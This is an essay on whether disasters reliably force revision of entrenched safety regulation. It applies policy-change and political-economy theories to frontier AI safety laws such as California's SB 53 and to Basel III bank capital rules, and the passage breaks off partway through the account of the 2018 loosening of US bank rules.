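# Whether Crises and Accidents Reliably Unlock Entrenched Safety Regulation

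## What it means for rules to be entrenched and for a crisis to unlock them

A codified risk regime is a body of binding rules, standards and supervisory practice that governs a hazard. Examples include bank capital rules, which set how much loss a bank must be able to absorb, and the licensing of nuclear reactors. Such regimes are slow to change, but governments have rewritten parts of several after disasters. They changed bank capital rules after the financial crisis of 2008, American reactor rules after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and aircraft certification after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019.

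People now cite these episodes in arguments about artificial intelligence. Legislators are writing the first laws on the most capable AI models while evidence on which precautions work is still thin. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

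One side of the resulting dispute fears that early safety rules will be based on what the leading companies were doing when the laws passed, and will stay that way even after everyone knows better. The other side replies that a serious accident would force a revision, since accidents did so in banking, nuclear power and aviation, which all had far more extensive rules than AI has. Getting the first law right matters much more if this reply is wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, also predicts that early choices will persist, but presents this as a reason to build safety in while the opportunity lasts.

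### How rules harden

Lock-in occurs when a rule or template persists because changing it has become difficult, even when a better one is known. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, uses the word more strictly, only for cases where a past choice puts the alternatives effectively out of reach. The milder sense suits regulation better, because a legislature can in principle repeal anything it has passed. An account of regulatory lock-in therefore has to explain why legislatures so often keep rules they could repeal.

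Rules become entrenched partly because companies have already paid for testing procedures, software and paperwork to fit them. Companies can't recover that money either way, but they can avoid spending more if the rule stays the same. They may even come to like the rule, since new competitors have to pay to comply with it too.

Inspectors, auditors, lawyers and compliance officers also learn to think in the rule's categories, and a different design would make some of that skill useless. This specialization leaves the regulator with few staff who could work out an alternative in detail.

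Organised beneficiaries also help keep rules in place. A testing firm whose business depends on a mandatory test gains a lot from keeping it. The cost is usually spread across many people who each lose a little, and most of them never hear of the test, so only the testing firm goes to the hearing.

Procedure is the last obstacle. A new statute needs a majority in each chamber and a signature, and a new agency rule typically needs a published proposal, a comment period and sometimes a defence in court. Opponents can stop the change at any of these steps, and the existing rule stays in force unless the change gets through all of them.

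The early internet shows how entrenchment builds up, although in that case a technical design became entrenched rather than a law. Bommasani and colleagues recount that its builders wrote the first protocols for a small community whose members trusted each other. Researchers were already warning about computer security in the 1970s. By 2002, when a study for the US Defense Department's research agency examined the network, commercial providers, governments, rights holders and millions of users all depended on it, and the chance to secure its foundations had passed.

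### Safety frameworks and the laws that refer to them

The AI rules at issue grew out of company documents called safety frameworks. A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of frontier AI (models at or near the limit of current capabilities) states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The evaluation organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks published by December 2025. A typical framework sets a threshold, such as the ability to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a biological weapon. The company commits to test for that ability and to add security and safeguards if a model has it. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for holding back a release, and eight include conditions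 for halting development.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, made the practice a legal duty. Its heaviest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework, review it every year, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The developer chooses its own thresholds and judges its own results. The legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily established frameworks as "an industry best practice".

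New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to implement, publish and follow frameworks from January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies Illinois as a third state with such a law. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to keep a safety and security framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. The code also adopts the central feature of the frameworks. In a passage quoted by METR, it has signatories define risk tiers by what a model can do.

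The template is spreading by imitation. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records that California's governor called SB 53 a blueprint for other states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only on condition that lawmakers amend it, and by March 2026 it closely tracked the Californian law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amendment also adopted California's definition of a reportable incident, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes. Each copy makes departing from the original more expensive, because a developer that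 already complies with one such law can comply with a similar one at little extra cost but must spend more to comply with a different one.

It is doubtful that any of this is entrenched yet. The company documents change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, four of them from February to May 2026. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of several companies' frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. A language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded independently of the author, so the exact share is uncertain, but the finding still suggests that the frameworks are not fixed. The laws could be overridden too. A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would displace state AI laws for three years, according to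 Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a Senate draft would also override them.

So the worry about lock-in is a forecast about the template more than the wording. Under this template, the company writes its own thresholds and runs its own tests, and the government checks that it has published them and kept to them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) counts the companies' frameworks among the "foundational imprints" of AI, early choices that leave lasting traces.

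SB 53 already shows how such a trace could form, because its threshold of 10²⁶ operations is written into the statute. The threshold counts the computing power used to train a model, including later fine-tuning, but not the computing power the model uses while answering. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from using more computing power while answering, so the threshold may come to miss models that matter. From January 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definition, but only the legislature can change it.

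### Sufficient, necessary, or only helpful

"Crises unlock regulation" can mean at least three things, and people in the dispute shift between these meanings. Let R be a reform of the rules within a set period and D a serious disaster.

- Crises are sufficient for reform: once a disaster has happened, reform follows. The probability of R given D is close to 1.
- Crises are necessary for reform: without a disaster, entrenched rules stay as they are. The probability of R without D is close to 0.
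- Crises raise the probability of reform: R is likelier with D than without it.

The reply to the lock-in worry works only if accidents are nearly sufficient for reform. Someone who says that an accident *would* force the revision of a bad AI law is predicting what follows accidents, and "reliably" allows only a few exceptions. The claim that accidents make reform more likely is much weaker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an entrenched rule has a 2% chance of reform in an ordinary period and a 20% chance after a disaster. The disaster makes reform ten times as likely, but four out of five disasters still don't lead to reform.

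The famous examples are weaker evidence than they seem that a crisis is sufficient for reform. People cite banking, nuclear power and aviation because their rules changed, and selecting cases by their outcome makes reform look more certain than it is. Starting from reforms and looking for a disaster behind each one shows how often disasters precede reform, which bears on whether they are necessary. A test of sufficiency has to start from disasters, including those nobody remembers as turning points, and count how many led to reform.

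One forgotten crisis began in 1988, when a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a worm, a self-copying program that compromised 5–10% of all machines on the internet within a day. The press covered it heavily, and researchers had identified the underlying weaknesses long before. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the response was to prosecute Morris, who became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and received probation, a fine and community service. The worm was what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden harm that catches the attention of the public and policymakers together, but that attention did not get the vulnerabilities fixed. It is a limited counterexample to the claim that crises unlock regulation, because the internet had no codified safety regime to unlock and the damage was small compared with that of a bank collapse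 or an air crash.

Anyone testing whether a serious disaster is sufficient for reform has to judge its seriousness by the harm done, before looking at what the legislature did. Otherwise, a defender of the claim could dismiss any disaster that didn't lead to reform as not serious enough. That may be true of the worm, but if a disaster counts as serious only when reform follows, the claim can never be proved false and can't help predict whether the next accident will lead to reform.

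It seems doubtful that AI rules need a crisis to change, though the evidence comes from young laws. New York rewrote the RAISE Act within months without a catastrophe, but the act had not yet taken effect, so few companies or officials had adapted to it. The EU provides slightly better evidence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists a 2026 regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that amends the AI Act of 2024.

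Legislators can also plan for revision from the start, which may let rules change without an accident. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warned that specific rules for frontier AI would become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. They advised governments to begin with broad principles under close oversight and add detailed rules as knowledge grows. *Radical Optionality* proposes regulatory definitions that officials can update faster than statutory ones.

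### Five questions for every case

Even when new rules follow a disaster, the case may not support the reply, because the rules may come too late, fail to address the problem or be undone later. The same five questions therefore apply to each case.

1. Did the rules change, and was the change a repair or a redesign? A repair adds or tightens requirements and leaves the regime's basic design in place. A redesign alters that design, for instance who decides, what is measured or who carries the burden of proof. Under SB 53, a shorter deadline for reporting incidents would be a repair. The Senate draft that Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes would be a redesign, because it would give the federal government the power to block a model that a developer had decided to release. If the fear is that the template will harden, repairs don't answer it.

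2. How long did it take? The clock runs from the event to the day the new rule binds, which can fall years after the law passes. In a field where companies revise their own policies several times a year, a slow reform may end up governing models that nobody uses any more.

3. Did the change address the cause? The conviction of Morris punished the man and left the machines as vulnerable as before. Legislators under pressure may also pass whatever proposal is ready, whether or not it would have prevented the accident.

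4. Did it last? Rollback is the later weakening, delay or repeal of a rule adopted after a crisis. The companies and officials who disliked the rule are still there when public attention moves on, so a verdict reached two years after a disaster can look quite different after ten.

5. How much harm came first? SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If only an event on that scale can correct the law, the correction arrives after the harm that the law exists to prevent. A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, would be a far cheaper trigger, provided that legislators act on it.

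## Theories of why a shock changes entrenched rules or fails to

According to the main theories of policy change, a disaster can change entrenched rules only if something else is also in place, such as a finished proposal, a group ready to campaign for it, or an opponent with too much to lose by continuing to resist. Political scientists built some of these theories to explain how governments come to act on a problem. Economists built others to explain why countries put up with ruinous budgets and tariffs for years, so their models need some adapting to apply to safety rules.

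### Three streams and a short window

The political scientist John Kingdon published the best-known account in 1984. Signé (2026) explains in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* that Kingdon built on a "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers arise separately and meet partly by chance. Kingdon divided this process into three streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals. In the politics stream, elections, lobbying and the public mood change what politicians are willing to back.

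In Kingdon's theory, the streams of problems, proposals and politics mostly run independently. A policy window is the short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, making large change possible. A disaster adds to the problem stream and may shift the public mood, but it doesn't supply a proposal. Drafting one usually takes longer than the window stays open, so policy entrepreneurs, Kingdon's term for people who spend their own time and money promoting an idea, attach a proposal they already have to the new problem. The theory therefore predicts that a reform adopted soon after a disaster will have been developed before it. If nobody has a proposal ready, the window is likely to close without a large change.

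Later scholars noticed that many issues reach the agenda but go no further. Signé describes a model by Herweg and colleagues in which an agenda window produces a proposal, which must then survive vetoes and win enough party support in a decision window. Øvald revised this in 2024, arguing that the agenda window yields only a commitment to act. On that account, a government can sincerely promise reform after an accident and still fail to deliver it. Hearings and ministerial promises are therefore poor evidence that a crisis has unlocked entrenched rules.

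Critics say the framework is flexible enough to describe almost any outcome afterwards. Signé reports attempts to fix this with indicators that an observer could check in advance, including a proposal's technical feasibility, its cost to the budget and the strength of organised opposition.

Signé also covers two studies that bear on AI. Schiff (2024) found that public attention to AI on social media influenced the agenda of the US Congress when people discussed the economy, but not when they discussed ethics. Khanal and colleagues (2025) argue that the largest technology companies now work in all three streams at once, promoting some problems over others, offering their own products as solutions, and paying for lobbying and research. If they are right, the industry's proposal may well be the one that is ready when an AI accident happens.

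### Long stability, then abrupt change

Kingdon's account has trouble explaining why some policies stay the same for decades while problems, proposals and governments come and go. In 1993, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed an explanation called punctuated equilibrium, in which abrupt changes interrupt long periods of stability. The stability comes from a policy monopoly, in which the same group controls both how everyone understands an issue and which institutions decide it. For example, as long as people see reactor safety as an engineering matter, complaints go to a body staffed by engineers, who respond with small adjustments.

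The monopoly breaks when outsiders take the issue to decision-makers who don't belong to it. Baumgartner and Jones called the search for a friendlier forum "venue shopping", for example by moving a dispute from a legislature to the courts or from local to federal government. A disaster can help by changing how people see the issue, since a valve setting is harder to treat as a technical detail after many deaths. This theory implies that a redesign should come with a change in who decides, so it gives little reason to expect more than a repair if the old circle also runs the inquiry and drafts the response.

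The theory describes the pattern of change better than its timing. It provides no way to predict which shock will break a monopoly, so a long period without change after a disaster is hard to treat as evidence against it.

### Why some disasters mobilise people

Thomas Birkland's 1998 article *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* compared natural disasters and industrial accidents. It found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field, and that they can lead interest groups to mobilise. Groups that want change try to widen the issue, while groups that like the existing rules try to contain it, which they can do by treating the accident as a freak event or as one operator's fault.

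Who wins after a shock depends partly on who was already organised. According to Signé's summary of Birkland, the outcome also depends on how much public interest in the field already existed and how clear the event's causes and harms are. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) contrasts the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident on these grounds. Everyone could see the oil from the tanker, and the outrage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over a law on cleaning up spills. The effects of Three Mile Island were intangible and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised, so that accident had less concrete results.

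*Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener 2014), a set of slides for a Duke University project on crises and regulation, lists other features of an event that matter, including surprise, repetition, total deaths, closeness to the audience, and whether people can identify a victim or a villain. Wiener also suggests that the same event may cause more scandal in a safer society, because people judge it against the risk they are used to. Most of the government responses in the slides, such as stricter standards, higher penalties and more monitoring, would count as repairs, while reorganising the responsible institutions comes closer to a redesign.

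The Duke project became a book, *Policy Shock* (2017), with chapters on the economics, psychology, politics and framing of crises, followed by case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) say they studied cases in which some regulatory change typically did follow, because they wanted to know how it happens. The book therefore can't show how often crises lead to such change. They suggest mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises without significant regulatory change, and cite the American acid rain programme of 1990 as a change without a crisis.

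### A war of attrition

In economics, *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1989) gives a more exact account of why governments let debt and inflation run on when everyone can see that they will have to stop. In its model, people agree on the need for reform but fight over who pays for it. Each of two groups holds out, hoping the other will give in first and accept the larger share of the new taxes. The model comes from biology, where two animals compete for a prize, fighting harms both, and the one that lasts longer wins.

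Each group knows how much the delay hurts it but can only guess how much it hurts its rival. Without that uncertainty there would be no delay, because a group that everyone knew to be the weaker would yield at once. As time passes and nobody yields, each side learns that its rival is tougher than it might have been. A group finally gives in when another moment of waiting costs as much as it can expect to gain:

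(chance that the rival yields in the next moment) × (what the group saves if the rival yields) = (what the wait costs the group)

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a crisis enters the model. A reform costs 100. The group that gives in pays 70 and the other pays 30, so outlasting the rival saves 40. Delay costs each group between 0 and 4 a month, with every value equally likely, and each group knows only its own figure. Under the rule above, a group whose monthly cost is *c* gives in after 40 × (1/*c* − 1/4) months if its rival has not already done so.

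A group that loses 2 a month therefore holds out for 10 months, while one that loses 1 a month would hold out for 30. If these two face each other, the group with the higher cost gives in and pays the 70, and the reform comes in month 10. This fits the rule, because the chance that its rival gives in is then about 5% a month, and 5% of 40 is 2, the same as the group's loss from waiting another month. If a crisis doubles all the costs, including the range from which they are drawn, the same group gives in after 40 × (1/4 − 1/8) = 5 months.

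| Situation | Saved by outlasting the rival | Monthly cost to the group that yields | Month of reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, burden split 70/30 | 40 | 2 | 10 |
| Crisis, burden split 70/30 | 40 | 4 | 5 |
| Calm, burden split 90/10 | 80 | 2 | 20 |
| Crisis, burden split 90/10 | 80 | 4 | 10 |
| Calm, burden split 50/50 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Reform comes sooner when delay costs more and later when the burden of reform is more unequal. Alesina and Drazen prove both patterns for their full model, in which debt also grows while the groups wait. In the table, a crisis that doubles the cost of delay brings reform no sooner if the burden also becomes unequal enough.

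According to the paper, any policy change with strong effects on who gets what can start such a contest, and a new safety regime has those effects. Inflation hurts the people doing the bargaining every month, but a bad safety rule may do almost no harm to the companies and officials who defend it between accidents. As that harm (*c* in the formula) approaches zero, the wait for reform grows without limit. In the model, a disaster shortens the wait only if it makes deadlock hurt someone with the power to block reform, through lost customers, lawsuits or an order to stop operating. Deaths among people outside the bargaining have no effect in the model until somebody turns them into that kind of harm.

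Anything that makes a crisis easier to bear also prolongs the delay before reform. Alesina and Drazen give the example of indexation, which raises wages and other payments in line with prices and so makes inflation easier to live with. Insurance or a government rescue could similarly delay reform by reducing an industry's losses after an accident.

The model also allows reform without a new shock, because costs accumulate until one side gives in. The paper that presents it notes that Raymond Poincaré's plan, which stabilised the French economy in 1926, closely resembled his plan of 1924, and that many parts of Israel's successful programme of July 1985 were earlier proposals that the government had rejected. It concludes that outside events on their own explain the timing poorly, since countries often fail to act when a shock arrives and then act when little has changed. *Who Adjusts and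 When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006), a study of many countries guided by the model, found that stabilisation was more likely in times of crisis, but also when a new government took office and when the government was strong.

### Why voters can reject a reform that would help most of them

Even a reform that would benefit a majority can fail. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows this with an example that can be restated as a village of 100 people. Forty work in an industry that the reform would help, and 60 work in one that it would hurt. Twenty of those 60 would switch industries and end up ahead, so 60 people in all would gain 0.2 each and 40 would lose 0.2 each.

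No one in the example is irrational, short-sighted or afraid of risk, but nobody in the declining industry knows which 20 of them would gain. Each of the 60 faces a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-in-three chance of losing 0.2, for an expected loss of about 0.067. All 60 vote no and the reform fails by 60 to 40, although 60 people would have ended up better off.

Uncertainty can also lead people to pass a reform that most of them come to regret. In a second example, everyone expects to gain and votes yes, but 70 in 100 turn out to lose. Once the reform is in place, people learn whether they gained or lost, and they can repeal it. When they reject a reform, they learn nothing new and reject it again, so the bias favours the existing rules.

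Fernandez and Rodrik remark that large trade liberalisations have nearly always come with a change of regime or an economic crisis, but their voting example contains no crisis. If one were added that made the old arrangement 0.07 worse for each of the 60, and the reform would spare them that loss, they would expect a slight gain from voting yes and the vote would flip. A shock of 0.05 would not change the vote. This suggests that a shock must pass a threshold, which depends on how much the undecided expect to lose from the reform.

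The theory also suggests which reforms last. Authoritarian governments in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey imposed trade reform over the objections of businesses, which later became its strongest defenders. Companies facing a new safety test are in a similar position because they can't know in advance whether they will pass it more cheaply than their competitors.

### How severe is severe enough?

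By the 1990s, economists who wrote about reform commonly said that crisis causes it. Rodrik (1996), in *Understanding Economic Policy Reform*, objected that this claim is close to empty. People consider reform only when they think current policies are failing, and a crisis is an extreme case of failure, so it is unsurprising that reform follows crisis. The claim is also nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can say of any country that fails to reform that its crisis is not yet severe enough. Luiz Carlos Bresser Pereira, briefly Brazil's finance minister in 1987, gave this explanation for his president's failure to support his budget package. Rodrik allowed that he might be right, but thought the explanation was little use for prediction. A theory of reform still needs to explain why South Korea's politicians change course at the first hint of trouble while Brazil's went to the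 brink of hyperinflation several times.

Rodrik also objected that the claim leaves open what the reform will contain. This objection gets less attention but matters just as much for safety rules. Governments typically responded to the debt crisis of the 1980s by tightening the controls they already had, and even Chile, Latin America's keenest liberaliser, raised its tariff. When governments in the region did reform, they balanced their budgets but also overhauled trade policies that had done little to cause the crisis.

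His explanation is that reformers used the emergency to combine several policies into one package. He estimates that, under plausible conditions, removing a 50% tariff shifts about five pesos between groups for every peso of overall gain, which makes it politically very difficult. If the tariff cut is bundled with a plan to end high inflation that raises everyone's income by 10%, the package shifts well under one peso per peso of gain, and lobbies that would have fought the tariff cut accept it. Legislators can also bundle measures after an accident, so a long new statute is weak evidence that anyone has dealt with the cause.

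To test the claim, researchers need to define severity as the harm done, set a deadline for reform, and count repairs separately from redesigns. They also need to compare crises with calm periods. Rodrik cites a list of countries that reformed without a crisis, including Australia and Portugal. If such reforms are common, some reforms that follow disasters would have happened anyway.

The claim is even more informative if it names a mechanism that researchers can measure separately. For example, if accidents are supposed to bring reform by making deadlock expensive for the industry, then an accident that cost the industry heavily but led to no reform within five years, despite a workable proposal, would be evidence against the claim.

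### Hasty laws or rare victories

Legal scholars disagree about whether the laws that crises produce are any good, and they have argued mainly about finance. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, Romano argues that legislators who want re-election have to be seen acting before anyone understands what went wrong, so they turn to proposals that policy entrepreneurs had designed for other problems. This is the downside of Kingdon's window, since a ready proposal makes quick action possible whether or not it fits the problem.

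Her main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after a run of corporate accounting scandals. She argues that research gave little support to the act's requirements for company boards and auditors, and that those requirements had no apparent bearing on how financial institutions fared in the crisis of 2007–2009. The second point is weaker, because Congress wrote the act to deal with dishonest accounts, not to help banks survive a panic.

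Romano adds that Congress is slow to correct such laws. It took decades to repeal its 1933 separation of commercial and investment banking, and eight years to exempt the smallest companies from one of Sarbanes-Oxley's audit requirements. She would therefore put an expiry date and a mandatory review in every crisis law, and let regulators grant waivers and experiment on a small scale. Romano and Levin (2021) make the same case in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy*.

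Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, accepts that crisis laws are often flawed but, unlike Romano, thinks waiting is the greater danger. Investors are numerous, scattered and badly organised, so the financial industry normally dominates rule-making. A crisis interrupts this by giving ambitious politicians a reason to take on the work of organising investors. If legislators wait for calm and a full understanding, the industry will be dominant again by the time they act.

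In Coffee's account, the victory is also temporary. After a strong law passes, implementation is equivocal, enforcement is tepid, and the legislature finally erodes the law, a pattern he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve." He thinks the law's flaws usually disappear quickly during this decline, and that protection against system-wide risk disappears too because it has no natural champion. Even investors' usual allies, such as unions, may side with the banks if stricter rules threaten lending and jobs. By 2012, two years after the Dodd-Frank Act, the rules on executive pay were already much weaker.

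Romano says that crisis laws are too hard to change, and Coffee says that they are too easy to weaken. Both can be right if a statute's text stays the same while agencies carry it out slowly or hardly at all. Some of Romano's figures fit that reading. Dodd-Frank called for 400 sets of final rules, and agencies had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary. Putting expiry dates on crisis laws would remove mistakes if Romano is right, but on Coffee's account it would force supporters of a good rule to get it passed again after the public had stopped paying attention.

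*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes a premise the two share, that these laws come from crises. It argues that many kinds of events set off financial legislation, and that the coalitions behind it rarely last and sometimes break up while the bill is still being debated. If so, a law's origin in a crisis may be a poor guide to its quality and lifespan.

### Predictions for the cases

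The theories overlap enough to say what the case histories should look like if they are right.

- A ready proposal. Quick reforms should closely resemble proposals that someone had published before the disaster. Kingdon and Romano both expect this, and the stabilisations that Alesina and Drazen describe fit it too. Where no proposal existed, the response should be slow or limited to repairs.
- Costs that reach the people who can block change. Reform should come faster when the industry loses money for as long as the matter stays unsettled, and slower when only outsiders suffer. The number of deaths should predict less than this does.
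- A visible cause and somebody organised to press the point. Birkland and Coffee both lead one to expect little from a disaster with a disputed cause and scattered victims.
- A bearable and predictable burden. Repairs should be much more common than redesigns, because a redesign creates larger losers and leaves more people unsure whether they will be among them.
- New people deciding. Redesign should tend to follow a change of government, or a transfer of the decision to a court, a legislature or a different agency.
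- Weakening once attention fades, unless the reform has created defenders of its own. If Coffee is right, it should show up in delayed deadlines and softer enforcement before anyone amends the statute. Romano would expect the flawed parts to survive as well.

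## Case history: bank capital rules after the 2008 financial crisis

Banking is probably the strongest case for the view that disasters correct bad rules. American employers cut nearly nine million jobs in the financial crisis that began in 2007. Regulators traced part of the damage to gaps in their own rules, and by the end of 2010 they had agreed on much stricter ones. As of early December 2026, however, the United States still had not adopted the last part of the reform and was lowering several of the requirements it had adopted.

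### How a capital ratio works

A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, mainly deposits, and partly with capital, which takes losses before depositors do. The most reliable capital is common equity, which is the money shareholders have paid in plus the profits the bank has kept. The rules also count some weaker kinds, such as long-term debt that is repaid only after depositors if the bank fails.

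Regulators want a bank with risky loans to hold more capital than a bank with safe ones. They therefore give each type of asset a risk weight, multiply, and add up the results to get risk-weighted assets:

common equity ratio = common equity ÷ sum of (each asset × its risk weight)

A hypothetical bank has $100 billion in assets, made up of $20 billion of government bonds with a risk weight of 0%, $40 billion of home loans at 50% and $40 billion of company loans at 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are $0 + $20 billion + $40 billion = $60 billion.

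The percentages come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from more than two dozen jurisdictions. Its standards are binding in a country only once that country writes them into its own rules. Under Basel II, the committee's 2004 standard, the invented bank needed total capital of 8% of its risk-weighted assets, or $4.8 billion. Only $1.2 billion of that, or 2% of risk-weighted assets, had to be common equity.

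Basel III kept the 8% total but changed what it had to consist of. According to the Basel Committee's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital* (2010), the minimum for common equity rose to 4.5%, and banks must hold another 2.5% as a "capital conservation buffer". A bank may draw on the buffer in bad times, but the smaller the buffer gets, the less the bank may pay out in dividends and bonuses. The minimum and the buffer together come to 7%, or $4.2 billion, three and a half times the old figure. National authorities can require up to 2.5% more during a lending boom, and the largest banks also carry a surcharge.

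The real increase was larger, because Basel III also stopped banks from counting some doubtful items as common equity. Suppose the bank reports $1.5 billion of common equity, including $0.5 billion of future tax savings that it will collect only if it makes a profit. It passes the Basel II test. Under Basel III, only $1 billion counts, so the bank is $3.2 billion short.

A bank's capital requirement still depends on the risk weights, and Basel II let large banks estimate many of their own with internal models. If a bank's model halves its risk-weighted assets, its requirement halves too. In 2017 the Basel Committee limited this with an output floor, which stops a bank from counting its risk-weighted assets as less than 72.5% of what they would be under the standard weights.

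| Rule applied to the invented bank | Risk-weighted assets ($bn) | Common equity required ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Basel II minimum (2%) | 60 | 1.2 |
| Basel III minimum (4.5%) | 60 | 2.7 |
| Basel III with conservation buffer (7%) | 60 | 4.2 |
| The same, if the bank's model halves its assets | 30 | 2.1 |
| The same, with the output floor of 2017 | 43.5 | 3.0 |

### What the crisis showed to be wrong

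The Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2010), which contains the new rules, begins by attributing the crisis to excessive borrowing by banks, both on and off their balance sheets, and to a decline in the amount and quality of their capital. The banks' losses came out of common equity, of which Basel II had required little.

The risk calculations had also missed some of the largest dangers, including complex trading positions and securities built from other securities. Basel II covered the risk that the other party to a derivative contract would default. During the crisis, banks lost more from declines in the other party's creditworthiness, which cut the value of the contract, than from actual defaults. The Basel Committee acknowledges in *Basel III* (2017) that, at the worst point of the crisis, many people no longer believed the ratios that banks reported.

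Basel II did not limit banks' total borrowing or require them to hold enough cash. Many banks with adequate capital still got into trouble because they relied on short-term funding that suddenly became unavailable. Some kept paying dividends as their condition worsened, because a bank that cut its dividend when others did not would have looked weak.

Basel II was hardly entrenched by then, though. The text the committee was revising was four years old, European banks had moved onto it only in 2007 and 2008, and most American banks were still using rules based on the first Basel standard, of 1988. The practice of weighting assets by risk was twenty years old, so whether it survived is a better test of what a crisis can unlock.

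### From quick changes to the package of 2017

The Basel Committee dealt first with banks' trading positions, which had caused many of the losses. In July 2009 it required banks to calculate their possible trading losses as if markets were in a year of severe stress, and it raised the capital charges on repackaged securities. The main changes were due to take effect by the end of 2011.

Central bank governors and heads of supervision agreed on the new capital percentages in September 2010, and the committee published the full rules that December. It gave banks years to comply so they could build up capital from profits and keep lending. The first increase in the minimum took effect in January 2013, the 4.5% minimum in 2015, and the full buffer in January 2019.

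Basel III also contained a leverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold capital of at least 3% of its total exposures, regardless of their risk. It set two common minimums for liquidity. One requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of stress, and the other requires it to fund hard-to-sell assets from stable sources.

The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, warned in *Financial regulatory reform* (2011) that "memories tend to be short" and urged regulators to finish while the crisis was still fresh. Regulators took until December 2017 to agree on how far to limit banks' own models. According to A&O Shearman's *Basel III Finally Finalized* (2017), the agreed standards were due to start in January 2022 and phase in over five years. The committee later delayed the start by a year because of the pandemic.

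Governments have adopted the 2017 package much more slowly than the 2010 one. American and European authorities wrote most of the 2010 package into their rules in 2013, and the United States went further, with a 5% leverage requirement for its largest banks. The EU has applied most of the 2017 package since January 2025 but has twice postponed the part on trading risk, most recently to January 2027. In 2025 Britain moved its start date to January 2027, partly to see what the United States would do. Governments worry that if they adopt first, their banks will lose business to countries that haven't, so one government's delay gives the others a reason to wait.

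### How much of it was redesign

The leverage ratio and the liquidity rules changed what regulators measure, so they count as redesigns under the definition used here. In the example, the leverage ratio requires $3 billion of capital no matter how safe the bank's model rates its loans. The leverage ratio was also a ready proposal, as Kingdon's theory predicts, because the United States had used one since the 1980s. The output floor had a new design, but it replaced an earlier floor in Basel II, as Shearman notes.

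These rules were added to a framework whose core stayed in place after the crisis. The committee described its work as building on the structure of Basel II. It kept risk weights and let large banks continue to use their own models for much of their lending. The treatment of government debt barely changed. Regulators can still let banks treat their own government's bonds as risk-free, and BBVA Research's *Watch Basel IV* (2017) reports that the committee could not agree on a change after nearly three years of talks.

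Several governments changed who supervises banks. The United States closed its Office of Thrift Supervision in 2011 and divided the work among other agencies. Britain abolished the Financial Services Authority in 2013 and gave bank supervision to the Bank of England. In 2014 the European Central Bank began supervising the euro area's largest banks. These changes redesigned supervision, but the new supervisors continued to apply risk-weighted capital rules.

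Regulators revised the Basel rules extensively and added two redesigned parts. Adding a second test was politically easier than scrapping the first, because banks and supervisors kept the models and skills they had already paid for. But it also made each new test easier to weaken separately. A later regulator can loosen the leverage ratio without changing anything else, and argue that the older risk-based rules are enough.

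### The loosening of 2018 and the bank failures of 2023

In May 2018 Congress raised the size at which a bank automatically faces the strictest federal standards from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank and the supervisor of its large banking groups, followed in 2019 with lighter liquidity and stress-test rules for many banks below the new line. (A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession, and the result helps set its capital requirement.)

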